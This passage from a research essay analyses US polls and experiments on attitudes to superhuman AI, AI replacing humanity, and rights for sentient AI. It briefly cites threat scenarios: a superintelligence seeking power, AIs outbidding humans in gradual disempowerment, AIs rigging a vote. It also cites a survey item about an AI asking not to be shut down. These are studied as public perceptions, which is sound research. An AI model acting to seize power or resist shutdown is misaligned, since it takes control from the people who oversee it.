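| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

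Each figure is the share of respondents who called the risk a very or somewhat good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The "high" group, about a quarter of the sample, correctly answered at least 12 of 16 questions about current AI.

The six figures span only five points, probably because most respondents were expressing one general attitude to superhuman AI rather than comparing the risks. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Americans think losing control over decisions is about as bad as dying out. Respondents with high scores separated the risks a little more and put extinction first. Among those with low scores, all six figures were near 50%, which might reflect indifference, confusion, or clicking through the survey.

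Oddly, about 23% of respondents also called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few of them may not mind extinction, but others probably thought the risk too remote to justify stopping, or were confused by a scale that rated reasons not to do something from good to bad. The list also didn't specify whether any AI would outlive humanity, so this was not a question about replacement.

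In the Institute's summary, 64% of respondents said that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette puts the share who chose "never" at 30%. That leaves roughly a third of adults who object only until that condition is met. Because the condition includes control, they have not agreed to be ruled by superhuman AI.

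### Opposing superintelligence, and fearing it

Other pollsters have asked about building superintelligence and found similar reluctance. Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", while 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers, so we can't conclude from them that voters oppose superintelligence because it would take control.

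*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report on polling by the firm Public First, found that just 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Nearly half (47%) considered it likely that a superintelligence would seek power for itself, and 40% that it would actively try to destroy human civilisation. Only about 30% thought it likely to radically accelerate economic growth, and 18% to end war.

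Given these expectations, opposition is unsurprising, and we can learn little from it about attitudes to a benign AI. To measure those attitudes, a pollster has to describe a benign AI to respondents, which is roughly what Blue Rose did.

Polls on the danger to human survival are even less direct evidence on this question. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about this danger, and 38% of the whole sample were very concerned. A CBS News poll that month found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll with a similar result about AI destroying humanity.

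Answers to Quinnipiac's question don't show whether people would accept being replaced by AI, because fear depends on how likely people think a disaster is. Someone who thinks a hostile AI could kill everyone within twenty years would be very concerned, but might still be glad to leave the world to a kind and conscious machine civilisation in some later century. A person who finds the idea of machines inheriting the Earth disgusting might not be concerned at all, because they think superintelligence is impossible. A survey question about a benign successor has to ask people to assume that no disaster occurs.

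Many fears about AI are about people misusing it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. A dictator or terrorist using a powerful AI is a frightening prospect, but it is different from AI replacing humanity.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate short statements about AI in ten years' time for likelihood, risk, benefit and how positive or negative they found them. On average, participants thought it somewhat likely that humans would no longer be able to control AI (a score of +18%), and they viewed this very negatively (−46%). They thought it somewhat unlikely that AI would make political decisions (−17%), and viewed that slightly more negatively (−50%). People can therefore expect to lose control of AI without accepting it. The study did not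 describe how well an uncontrolled AI would behave, and participants probably imagined the worst.

### Wording, sponsors and improvised answers

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid innovation, has criticised how Blue Rose asks about AI. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked the firm's March 2026 report on AI and the cost of living as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. ITIF objected that respondents had to choose between helping American workers and letting tech companies profit while eliminating jobs, as if no policy could do both. It also pointed out that the report ended by testing which messages increase support for Democrats, using an advertisement with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

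The complaint about forced choices is fair, and a partisan purpose is a good reason to read the questions closely. ITIF's charge that Blue Rose presented the economy as "rigged for the elite" and then treated 64% agreement as confirmation is weaker. The table in Blue Rose Research (2026) shows that 26% chose an opposing statement, that things in America are mostly fair for everyone, and 10% chose "not sure". The two statements are a crude pair, since a person might think the system both somewhat rigged and somewhat fair, but they did not push everyone toward the same answer.

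ITIF also accused Blue Rose of burying its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, while leading with a "science-fiction hypothetical", the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. The two findings are compatible, because people can like the AI they use and dread a far more powerful one. The hypothetical is also the relevant question for attitudes to handover. ITIF was writing eight months before the November poll, so its criticisms don't show that the later questions had the same faults, but they do make the precise wording of those questions more important.

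The Future of Life Institute also has an interest in the results of its 2025 survey, because it campaigns to steer AI away from large-scale risks. It concluded that the survey gave policymakers a clear mandate. The description of superhuman AI that respondents read may have influenced their answers. It mentioned strategic planning that can "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations", but it also mentioned scientific discoveries and described a controversy over enormous benefits and extreme risks. The Institute encouraged independent researchers to do more such studies.

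One way to check for sponsor bias is to compare polls from sponsors who want opposite things. Daniel Castro, who wrote the foreword to the Public First report as director of the Center for Data Innovation, complained that the media regularly vilify AI and hoped that public support would grow. Yet only 23% of that report's respondents liked the idea of creating a superintelligence, which is the kind of result the Future of Life Institute would have wanted. Opposition to building superintelligence therefore does not seem to be merely a product of leading questions from its opponents. The finding that 41% of young voters would hand most policy to an AI can't be checked this way, because it comes from one sponsor and one set of loaded questions.

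Wording can affect answers even when nobody is trying to influence them. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race, half of Quinnipiac's 73%. Eighteen months of news about AI may explain much of the difference, but it is also much easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" than that it could actually end the human race. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, notes that the balance between concern and optimism can vary between surveys and that many people express both.

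Perhaps the hardest problem is that many respondents are making up their minds as they answer. In 2024, 44% of Americans told Public First they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence. Two years later, the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what they would have got by guessing. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. People don't need technical knowledge to object to being ruled by a machine, but those who have never thought about the matter have to rely on whatever comes to mind, such as a film, a bad experience with a chatbot, or the sentence the pollster has just read out.

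Party loyalty can also affect people's answers. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, Rutgers found the reverse, with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident, while the national figure stayed at about 46%. The change in control of the White House between the two surveys may be the reason. Because partisan opinions can reverse within two years, they are a poor guide to how people would feel about a permanent transfer of power.

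Survey answers about AI can be hard to reconcile, even among people who work with it. Among AI and machine-learning workers in the Bryson Gillette survey, the most popular approach was slow, heavily regulated development, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* found that participants rated AI making political decisions more negatively than AI destroying humanity. Hardly anyone would say that after thinking about the two together. Participants may have been reacting to how realistic each statement sounded, or to how much they already disliked the idea. A poll asking them about AI successors would probably measure the same kind of reaction.

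## Would the public accept living alongside AIs that have rights?

If advanced AI arrives, the main alternative to replacement is coexistence. Americans seem willing to accept some of what that would involve. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 38% supported giving them legal rights. But most Americans would rather nobody built such AIs, with 69% supporting a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans.

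These figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, has run since 2021. The institute surveyed 3,500 adults across three waves, one in 2021 and two in 2023, using samples matched to the US census. Participants read that sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, and that "robots/AIs" could be robots, computer programs or virtual copies of human brains, with or without a physical body.

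### Protecting what one would not build

A person can oppose human cloning and still insist that a cloned child should have the same rights as any other child. Someone could likewise oppose creating sentient AI but support rights for any that exist, because whether to create a being is a different question from how to treat it once it exists. If sentient AIs would have a claim to protection, that even gives people who don't want to take on that duty a reason not to build them.

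The headline figures don't show how many people support both a ban on sentient AI and legal rights. The 69% support for a ban comes from the second 2023 survey, a supplement about AI safety, risk and regulation. The question about rights appeared in that year's main wave, where 62% supported a ban and 38% supported legal rights. Since those figures add up to 100%, the two groups might not overlap at all.

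Some people must have wanted both a ban on sentient AI and respect for any that existed, unless about a quarter of the sample had no opinion on each question. Support for the two views, at 62% and 71%, adds up to 133%. Both percentages leave out people who answered "no opinion", so the overlap is smaller than that total suggests.

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) provides better evidence that the two views are compatible. Among the 2,401 people in the 2021 wave and the main 2023 wave, those who favoured bans were only slightly less likely to think that a world with sentient AIs would need advocacy for AI rights (a correlation of −0.14).

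Some people may want a ban for the AIs' own sake, since AIs that are never built cannot suffer. The institute counts support for such bans among the attitudes that could benefit sentient AIs. But fear seems to matter more for most people. Support for bans was higher among people who believed more strongly that AI may harm people (a correlation of 0.47), and slightly lower among those who attributed more of a mind to current AIs (−0.12).

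The measure of support for bans in these correlations averages answers to three questions, about global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Participants who wanted one ban tended to want the others, which suggests that many people who oppose creating sentient AI would not welcome a merger of humans and machines as a compromise. The question format may also help explain why the same person supports both protection and a ban. Participants rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

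### Support for a ban since 2021

When the institute repeated the survey in late 2024, support for a ban on sentient AI had reached 66% (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

| Survey | Respondents | Support a ban on sentient AI | Believe sentient AI already exists | Have had a conversation with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% | 16% | 16% |
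| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| May–July 2023 (supplement) | 1,099 | 69% | – | – |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% | 17% | 29% |

Chance could easily explain either four-point rise between the main waves, but it would seldom produce an eight-point rise over three years in samples of this size. The trend is harder to interpret because support was seven points higher in the supplement, which was conducted within weeks of the main 2023 wave. The supplement's focus on safety and regulation may have made people more willing to support bans. If so, the surrounding questions can affect answers almost as much as three years of news. The main waves are the fairer comparison because the institute kept their method nearly the same.

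Support for a ban on sentient AI does not seem to be growing because more people believe that sentient AI already exists. The share of Americans who had talked with an AI almost doubled between 2021 and 2024, but the share who thought that sentient AI existed barely changed. In 2024, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was impossible and 40% were not sure. Many people who support a ban must therefore doubt that sentient AI will ever exist.

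Most other attitudes were also stable, at least up to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 measures from before and after the release of ChatGPT and found significant changes in only nine. Americans felt more threatened by AI and saw more of a mind in it. The median forecast for the arrival of sentient AI fell from ten years to five, but that change was not statistically significant. The median also excludes people who thought sentient AI would never arrive.

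Pauketat and colleagues worried that attention to the dangers of AI might reduce concern for AIs themselves. In 2021, people who were more cautious about developing AI tended to care less about future sentient AIs. By 2023, people felt more threatened by AI, and support for protecting sentient AIs had fallen, though not significantly. The researchers suggested that if this continued, people could come to treat sentient AIs as they treat farmed animals, acknowledging that they can suffer without giving them the protection that would seem to follow.

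The 2024 results give some reason to doubt that fear of AI reduces moral concern for it. The institute put the same questions to its usual sample and to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. The Prolific sample saw less danger in AI than the usual sample did, but it also expressed less moral concern for AIs. However, the groups differed in many other ways, including that the Prolific sample was more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI, so the comparison cannot show how fear affects an individual's concern.

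According to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), the institute ran another wave in 2025. Its results could show whether support for a ban kept rising as AI companions and agents became more common.

### What Americans expect of a world with sentient AI

In the 2021 wave and the main 2023 wave, participants also imagined that sentient AIs had become widespread and made six forecasts about that world, each on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Three forecasts were about how AIs would be treated, and three were about whether their interests would matter as social issues. The last column of the table below shows how much of the variation in answers Pauketat and colleagues could explain with demographic traits, beliefs and attitudes.

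| In this future, to what extent... | Average answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| are AIs used as subjects in scientific and medical research? | 3.43 | 15% |
| are AIs exploited for their labour? | 3.25 | 12% |
| is it important to reduce the percentage of sentient AIs that are unhappy? | 3.05 | 27% |
| is the welfare of AIs an important social issue? | 2.94 | 35% |
| is advocacy for AI rights necessary? | 2.93 | 40% |
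| are AIs treated cruelly? | 2.79 | 22% |

People more readily expected humans to use sentient AIs than to be deliberately cruel to them. All six averages are close to the middle of the scale, but individual answers varied widely. Some people may have chosen the middle because they didn't know.

Seeing more of a mind in current AIs, tending to attribute human qualities to machines, and being politically liberal each predicted higher answers to all six questions. People who believed that artificial beings contain a spirit also gave higher answers to every question except the one about research. Older people expected more exploitation and more use in research, but they expected AI welfare and rights to matter more. Non-religious people expected more exploitation, more cruelty and a greater need for advocacy.

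The same traits predicted both cruelty and concern, and people who expected more cruelty were also much more likely to think that advocacy for AI rights would be necessary (a correlation of 0.60). They may have been imagining something like the history of animal welfare, in which mistreatment led to a movement against it. A simpler possible explanation is that some people gave high answers to every question, which would strengthen all of these links.

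After the researchers took the other traits into account, people who felt more threatened by AI expected slightly more cruelty towards AIs and saw slightly less need for rights advocacy. None of these results shows that a trait caused an expectation.

Expecting AIs to be exploited is also different from approving of it. A person who foresees forced labour for sentient AIs might support a ban for that reason. The questions also imply that humans still largely decide how AIs live, so the answers reveal little about whether people would accept AIs as equals, and even less about whether they would accept them as successors.

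### Comparing 38% in favour with 72% against

In the November 2026 Blue Rose poll of American adults, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, as Teslo reports. In 2023, 38% supported them. This may not mean that the public has turned against AI rights, because the first figure counts opponents and the second counts supporters, and the two may use different denominators.

The AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion, so if 38% agreed in 2023, 62% of those with a view disagreed. In the Blue Rose poll, 72% were opposed. If everyone in that poll had to choose a side, opposition was ten points higher than in AIMS. If people could say they were unsure, the gap could be larger. For instance, if a hypothetical 15% were unsure, as on the poll's question about a world without work, then 13% would have supported legal rights, and opposition among those with a view would be 85%, a gap of 23 points.

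Wording could explain much of the remaining difference. The AIMS question was about *sentient* AIs, and its participants had read a definition that mentioned happiness and suffering. Teslo's summary of the Blue Rose result mentions only "AI". If the Blue Rose question did too, many respondents were probably thinking of the chatbots they use, which few Americans believe to be sentient. Someone could consistently support rights for a machine that suffers while opposing them for a chatbot. Vignette studies that vary the AI's sentience are a better test of how much sentience matters.

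In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found that Americans' moral concern also depended on the kind of AI. It differed between almost every pair of types they asked about, which ranged from cleaning robots and language algorithms to exact digital copies of human brains. Because the AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" included virtual copies of brains, some of the 38% may have been thinking of something close to a digital person.

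"Legal rights" is vague too. It could mean protection from torture, or the right to own property, sue people and vote. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported respect for AIs, but only 38% supported legal rights for them. Respondents may have thought of rights that give AIs power when a poll was about AI running society, and of rights that protect AIs from people when a survey was about the moral treatment of AIs.

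The choice of sample could account for several more points. In 2024, 66% of the institute's usual sample supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample, although both were meant to be representative and answered the same question in the same two months. That nine-point difference is almost as large as the smallest plausible gap between the AIMS and Blue Rose results. Pauketat and colleagues found significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the survey's items, and the demographic differences they measured did not reliably explain the differences in answers.

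The public may still have become more opposed to AI rights between 2023 and 2026. Rutgers reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and angry people may be less willing to give AIs rights. But the two surveys differ in so many other ways that nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from a change in opinion. To find out, a pollster would have to repeat one of the questions with the same wording, answer options and kind of sample.

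In both surveys, most people with a view opposed legal rights. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how far ordinary people want the law to protect sentient AI, notes that earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand had generally found only minorities in favour of any legal rights for robots. It also describes a study in which law professors were less supportive of general legal protection for AI, even when it was explicitly assumed to be sentient, than for other groups that people think the law neglects, such as animals.

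### Sharing power, land and resources

Besides settling what legal protection AIs should have, humans and AIs living together would have to decide who governs and who owns what. The closest survey question on political power comes from IE University, which asked in 2021 about giving some parliamentary seats to an AI. Most Europeans supported the idea and most Americans opposed it. But that AI would have made decisions on behalf of human citizens. IE University did not ask whether AIs should have their own representatives, or whether an AI's interests should count when parliament votes.

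Americans seem most comfortable with AI when its role is limited and people know it is being used. The Rutgers survey found little support for letting AI make final decisions about people, and 76% want employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or job applicants. These answers concern AI used as a tool, and people might set different conditions for sentient AIs living alongside them. Still, an AI barred from making final decisions would have much less power than an equal partner in government.

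Land and resources may be the harder problem. In Tegmark's Libertarian Utopia, property rights help humans and AIs live together peacefully, but in the harsher version of gradual disempowerment, AIs outbid people for resources that people need. The right to own property could therefore support coexistence or lead to replacement, depending on how much the AIs could buy. Someone might reasonably want the law to protect AIs from suffering but not let them own property, and a single survey question about "legal rights" would not reveal that distinction.

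In the Blue Rose poll, 45% of Americans wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, which means they reject living alongside them whatever rights either side would have. The other 55% do not necessarily accept coexistence.

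## Which features of a scenario make replacement more or less acceptable?

No published vignette study appears to have tested which features of a replacement scenario affect people's willingness to accept it. Researchers have run experiments on narrower questions, such as how people should treat an AI assistant or whether a digital person could suffer. These experiments are relevant to four features: whether the successor is conscious, whether it shares human values, whether the change is gradual, and whether humans agree to it. The results are clearest for consciousness. People care more about AIs if they are conscious, but this does not reliably make people more willing to see advanced AI built.

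### A conscious successor

People often imagine advanced AI as both sentient and autonomous (able to set its own goals and act on them), so it is hard to know which trait they are reacting to. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans that separated the two. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. The versions differed in whether Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, and in whether it had sensations and moods, such as intense pleasure from a cool breeze.

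Participants then rated how much moral consideration AIs in general deserve, how harmful AI may be to people, and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI. The table shows how the last two ratings changed when Corion was autonomous or sentient.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: AI seen as harmful | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: AI seen as harmful | Sentience: support for bans |
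|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher | No clear change | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Sentience slightly increased moral concern in all three experiments that varied it. In the second experiment, participants who read about a sentient Corion scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale of whether fairness applies to AIs. The effect of sentience on support for bans was inconsistent and disappeared in the largest experiment.

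In these experiments, autonomy made AI seem more harmful every time. AIs that replaced humanity and carried on a civilisation by themselves would have to be autonomous, though they wouldn't have to be conscious.

People also associate sentience with autonomy. The second experiment didn't tell participants whether Corion was autonomous, but they rated the sentient version about 37 points higher for autonomy on a 100-point scale. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this could be why sentience seemed threatening in that experiment but not in the later ones, which described both features.

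These experiments bear only indirectly on replacement. Corion was an office worker with an unfair boss, and the questions were about AI in general. People may feel they should treat an AI fairly and still be unwilling to be replaced by it.

Consciousness might even count against a successor. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, co-host Calum Chace says that when he asks audiences at talks whether the first superintelligence should be conscious, almost everybody says no because they think of the Terminator. This is an anecdote about people who attend talks on AI, and they were presumably worried about what a conscious machine would do to them. That worry would no longer apply if humans had already left the world peacefully.

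### Doubts about digital people

People may doubt that a successor is conscious even if it is an exact digital copy of a human being. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) discusses an experiment by the psychologists Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola, who asked 400 Americans to imagine computer simulations of whole people with the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants rated these digital humans and chimpanzees on a scale where a typical human scores 100. They gave digital humans 54 for their capacity to suffer and chimpanzees 87. For how bad it would be to harm one, the scores were 44 and 84.

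Allen and Caviola concluded that people value digital humans less mainly because they doubt that digital humans can be sentient. In their data, each extra point for capacity to suffer went with about 0.65 extra points for the badness of harm. At that rate, the 34-point gap between digital humans and chimpanzees in capacity to suffer would account for about 22 of the 40 points that separate them on the badness of harm. Doubt about sentience therefore seems to explain much of the difference, but there may be another reason, such as a preference for biological beings. Noise in the ratings could also make the link between capacity to suffer and badness of harm look weaker than it is.

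Ali Ladak and colleagues call such a preference substratism. *Substratism* describes five studies with 2,129 participants and an eight-item scale that measures this bias against minds that run on silicon. People who scored higher were more likely to put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and when donating to charity. The bias had little or no connection with other prejudices. Sabine writes in the science newsletter *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents* that participants who had to choose favoured protecting one biological human over about 1,000 exact digital copies.

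If that ratio reflects a preference for biological beings, evidence of consciousness would do little to make a digital successor acceptable. But the participants may not have believed that the copies could feel anything, despite what they read, and that would be a good reason to save the one human. The two explanations overlap. *Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* reports three experiments with 652 adults, in which beliefs about consciousness partly explained why people gave more weight to beings that are biologically similar to humans.

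Ladak and Caviola tested how much it would take to convince people. Their paper, *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, covers five experiments with 3,455 participants. In the main one, people imagined meeting a warm, slightly shy new colleague called Emma in the year 2100, and then learning that she was an AI. They rated how far Emma had "real feelings", and did the same for ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human. Each of six groups read a different version. The first five versions added one reason after another to believe in her feelings, and the sixth gave her a human past. Caviola described the results to PRISM:

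| What participants read about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She looks and behaves like a human in a one-hour video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts also agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and an ant |
| Participants also talk to her daily for a year and form a strong bond | Still below an ant |
| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Slightly below an ant |
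| She also has a lifelike robotic body | Level with an ant |
| She is a childhood friend who chose to have chips replace her brain, neuron by neuron | Above an ant, but closer to it than to a chimpanzee |

Participants were deeply divided, which the averages don't show. Many gave Emma very low ratings and many others gave very high ones, especially in the more advanced versions. If a replacement scenario described the successors as "conscious", readers would therefore disagree about whether that future had anyone in it.

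People seem to give little weight to what an AI says about itself. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to rate uses and treatments of AI from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). Participants found it fairly acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24 on average). They found it less acceptable for a workplace to treat an AI of human-like intelligence as property to buy, sell or discard (3.65). Most of them presumably didn't believe that the AI was conscious, but people who accept shutting down an AI that asks to go on existing seem unlikely to think it has a strong claim to replace humanity.

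### Shared values

A successor could share human values by treating people well, or by caring about the things people care about, such as friendship, fairness and music. Experiments on trust in AI are mostly relevant to how it treats people. Once humans are gone, a successor can share their values only by continuing to care about the same things.

One experiment that Pauketat and colleagues cite comes close to comparing values with consciousness. People played against robots in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. They trusted robots that expressed moral values more than robots that expressed emotions, which suggests that good values might reassure people more than an inner life would. But the experiment varied what the robots expressed, not whether they had values or consciousness, and people who trust a robot in a game may still not want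 robots to replace humanity.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes a similar pattern in other research, in which people's trust in an AI depends on why and how it acts as well as on what it can do. If the same is true of replacement, people would find a highly capable successor with strange motives less acceptable than a less capable one with familiar motives. Capability might even make strange motives worse, since it would help the AI act on them.

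It may be hard to convince people that a successor is good. Pauketat and colleagues also cite research in which people attributed less moral character to AIs than to humans in stories of virtue and vice. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants read about the actions of a chatbot or human assistant at work, then judged AIs or humans as a group. People judged all AIs for the actions of one. Someone who has just seen news of an AI deceiving its users may therefore doubt a scenario that describes AI successors as kind.

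The utopia version of the extinction experiment by Schubert and colleagues suggests that people care how good the long-run future is, but the inhabitants of that future were human. To find out whether people would value a similar future for AIs, an experiment would have to keep that future's art, peace and friendship the same and change only who enjoys them.

### Gradual change

A slow replacement could avoid violence and early deaths. Going by the sterilisation and painless-extinction results, people might find that less terrible than a massacre, but many would still object.

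Emma's sixth version is the closest of these experiments to a gradual replacement. It had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. The chips replaced Emma's neurons one at a time, and at each step she said that she felt the same. She had also chosen the surgery, kept her biological body and memories, and been the participant's friend since childhood. Any of these could have persuaded people that her feelings were real. Participants also weren't asked whether her transformation was acceptable, or whether everyone should do the same. If everyone did, humans would merge with AI rather than be replaced by separate AIs.

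Eriksson and colleagues asked about the acceptability of merging with AI. Each participant rated 12 uses from a list of 100, so only about 70 people rated each use, and small differences between the averages mean little. Before rating a use's acceptability, participants ticked which of five qualities applied to it. The table gives some of the uses most relevant to replacement and, for three of the qualities, the share of raters who ticked each one.

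| Use of AI | Average acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with AI to regain physical abilities lost through injury or illness | 4.36 | 38% | 44% | 8% |
| Replacing a worker because an AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 35% | 40% | 44% |
| Managing electricity and water systems | 3.51 | 81% | 29% | 49% |
| Merging with AI to enhance one's cognitive abilities | 2.70 | 57% | 64% | 19% |
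| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| Drafting new political policies | 2.62 | 69% | 44% | 65% |
| Making an AI version of oneself to interact with others after death | 2.42 | 30% | 92% | 3% |
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 62% | 64% |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people were mildly in favour of merging with AI to repair the body and clearly against it to improve the mind. A gradual merger could easily begin with repair and lead to enhancement, for instance if an implant that treats memory loss also improved healthy memories. Participants judged each use separately, so the ratings don't show whether people who had accepted the treatment would then accept the enhancement.

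Familiarity might make people more accepting. People with more experience of a use of AI tended to find it more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. One possible explanation is that people grow used to AI as it takes on more of life, and a slow replacement would give them time to do so. Another is that people are more likely to try something they already approve of. The study could not separate the two explanations.

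None of these results comes from varying how quickly humans lose control. An experiment that did so would have to state whether people could still have stopped the change. A change that takes 300 years gives people time to notice and stop it, but in gradual disempowerment they lose the power to stop it along the way.

### Human consent

The ratings by Eriksson and colleagues also offer a clue about consent. The researchers used the five qualities (the three in the table, plus dishonesty and benefit) to predict how acceptable each use would be. For uses by organisations, such as judging court cases, reduced accountability made a use less acceptable even after controlling for the other qualities. The model predicts that acceptability would be about 0.4 points lower if 65% of raters thought a use reduced accountability than if 25% did. For personal uses, the same change made almost no difference.

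One possible reason is that people mind unaccountable power more when someone else uses it over them than when they make a choice for themselves. If so, a replacement imposed by a company or a machine would be less acceptable than one that humanity chose. But accountability differs from consent, since voters can freely elect a leader whom nobody can then hold to account, and a government can answer in court for a policy it imposed without a vote. The participants were also judging uses of AI in a society that humans still run, so their views may not extend to replacement.

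People do not seem to approve of something just because it is freely chosen. Adults who enhance their own minds or have romantic relationships with AI robots are making personal decisions, yet people rated these choices only 2.70 and 1.89, respectively, and 97% called the robot romance unnatural. If replacement seems unnatural in the same way, many people might reject it even after a fair vote.

It is also unclear whose consent would count. A person can agree to have their own brain replaced, as Emma did, but they can't agree on behalf of their neighbours. Even if a worldwide vote passed, a minority would have refused, and children born later would have had no say. "Humanity agreed" could mean that 51% voted yes, that everyone did, or that each person decided only for themselves and nobody chose to have children. Respondents might accept replacement in one of these cases but not in the others.

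### An experiment on replacement itself

To compare the four features directly, researchers would need to test every combination. The Corion experiments did this for autonomy and sentience. In the largest experiment, participants showed the least moral concern for AIs in general after reading about a Corion with neither capacity. Reading about a Corion with both did not reliably raise concern above the level for a Corion with just one, which researchers would have missed if they had tested each feature separately.

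The following design is an illustration, not a study that anyone has run. Every version would state that no humans remain, that AIs carry on civilisation, and that nobody died early. Only these details would change:

| Feature | One wording | The other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | The AIs have feelings as rich as those of humans | The AIs are intelligent but feel nothing |
| Values | They care about friendship, fairness and beauty | They pursue goals that humans would find pointless |
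| Speed | Births decline slowly over 1,000 years | Births stop within a year, and the last humans die of old age about a century later |
| Consent | Humanity chose this in a free worldwide vote | Nobody asked humanity |

Four features with two wordings each make 16 versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). With 1,600 respondents, 100 people would read each version. To measure the effect of consciousness, the researchers would compare all 800 people who read about conscious AIs with the 800 who read about AIs that feel nothing. Because they would assign the versions at random, the other three features would be balanced across the two groups.

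Suppose that about 30% of respondents find replacement acceptable. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups of 800 would be 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/800 + 0.3 × 0.7/800), or about 4.5 percentage points. If 33% accepted conscious successors and 27% accepted the others, the six-point difference would be larger than chance would usually produce, but a three-point difference would not be. The researchers could use the same respondents to test the other three features.

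An interaction, such as consent mattering more when the successors are conscious, is harder to measure. Researchers would have to estimate the effect of consent twice, once among people who read about conscious AIs and once among people who read about AIs that feel nothing, comparing 400 people with 400 each time. The margin of error on the difference between the two effects would be about nine points, and halving it to 4.5 would take 6,400 respondents. Comparing just two of the 16 versions, with 100 people each, would give a margin of almost 13 points. The third experiment by Pauketat and colleagues was too small to measure interactions well, and they roughly doubled the sample for the fourth.

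The design would also need two comparison scenarios, one in which humanity continues and one in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Without the second, researchers couldn't tell whether people who gave a low rating disliked AI successors or just the end of humanity. The questions should separate tolerating an outcome from wanting it, and let people say they are unsure. The researchers would also have to watch for combinations of features that seem implausible. For example, some respondents may not believe that humanity would freely vote for successors with pointless goals, and may suspect the AIs rigged the vote.

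### When respondents don't believe the scenario

The main weakness of such experiments is that participants may not believe an AI is conscious or kind just because the scenario says so, and Emma's ratings suggest that many won't. Ladak and Caviola also found that only 25% of participants thought an AI could ever have feelings, while 44% ruled it out and 31% were uncertain.

If many respondents don't believe a scenario's claim that the AIs are conscious, the average result can hide a large effect among those who do. Suppose that the words "the AIs have feelings" convince only 25% of respondents, and that believing this makes them 20 percentage points more likely to accept replacement. The average effect would then be 5 points, barely outside the experiment's 4.5-point margin of error.

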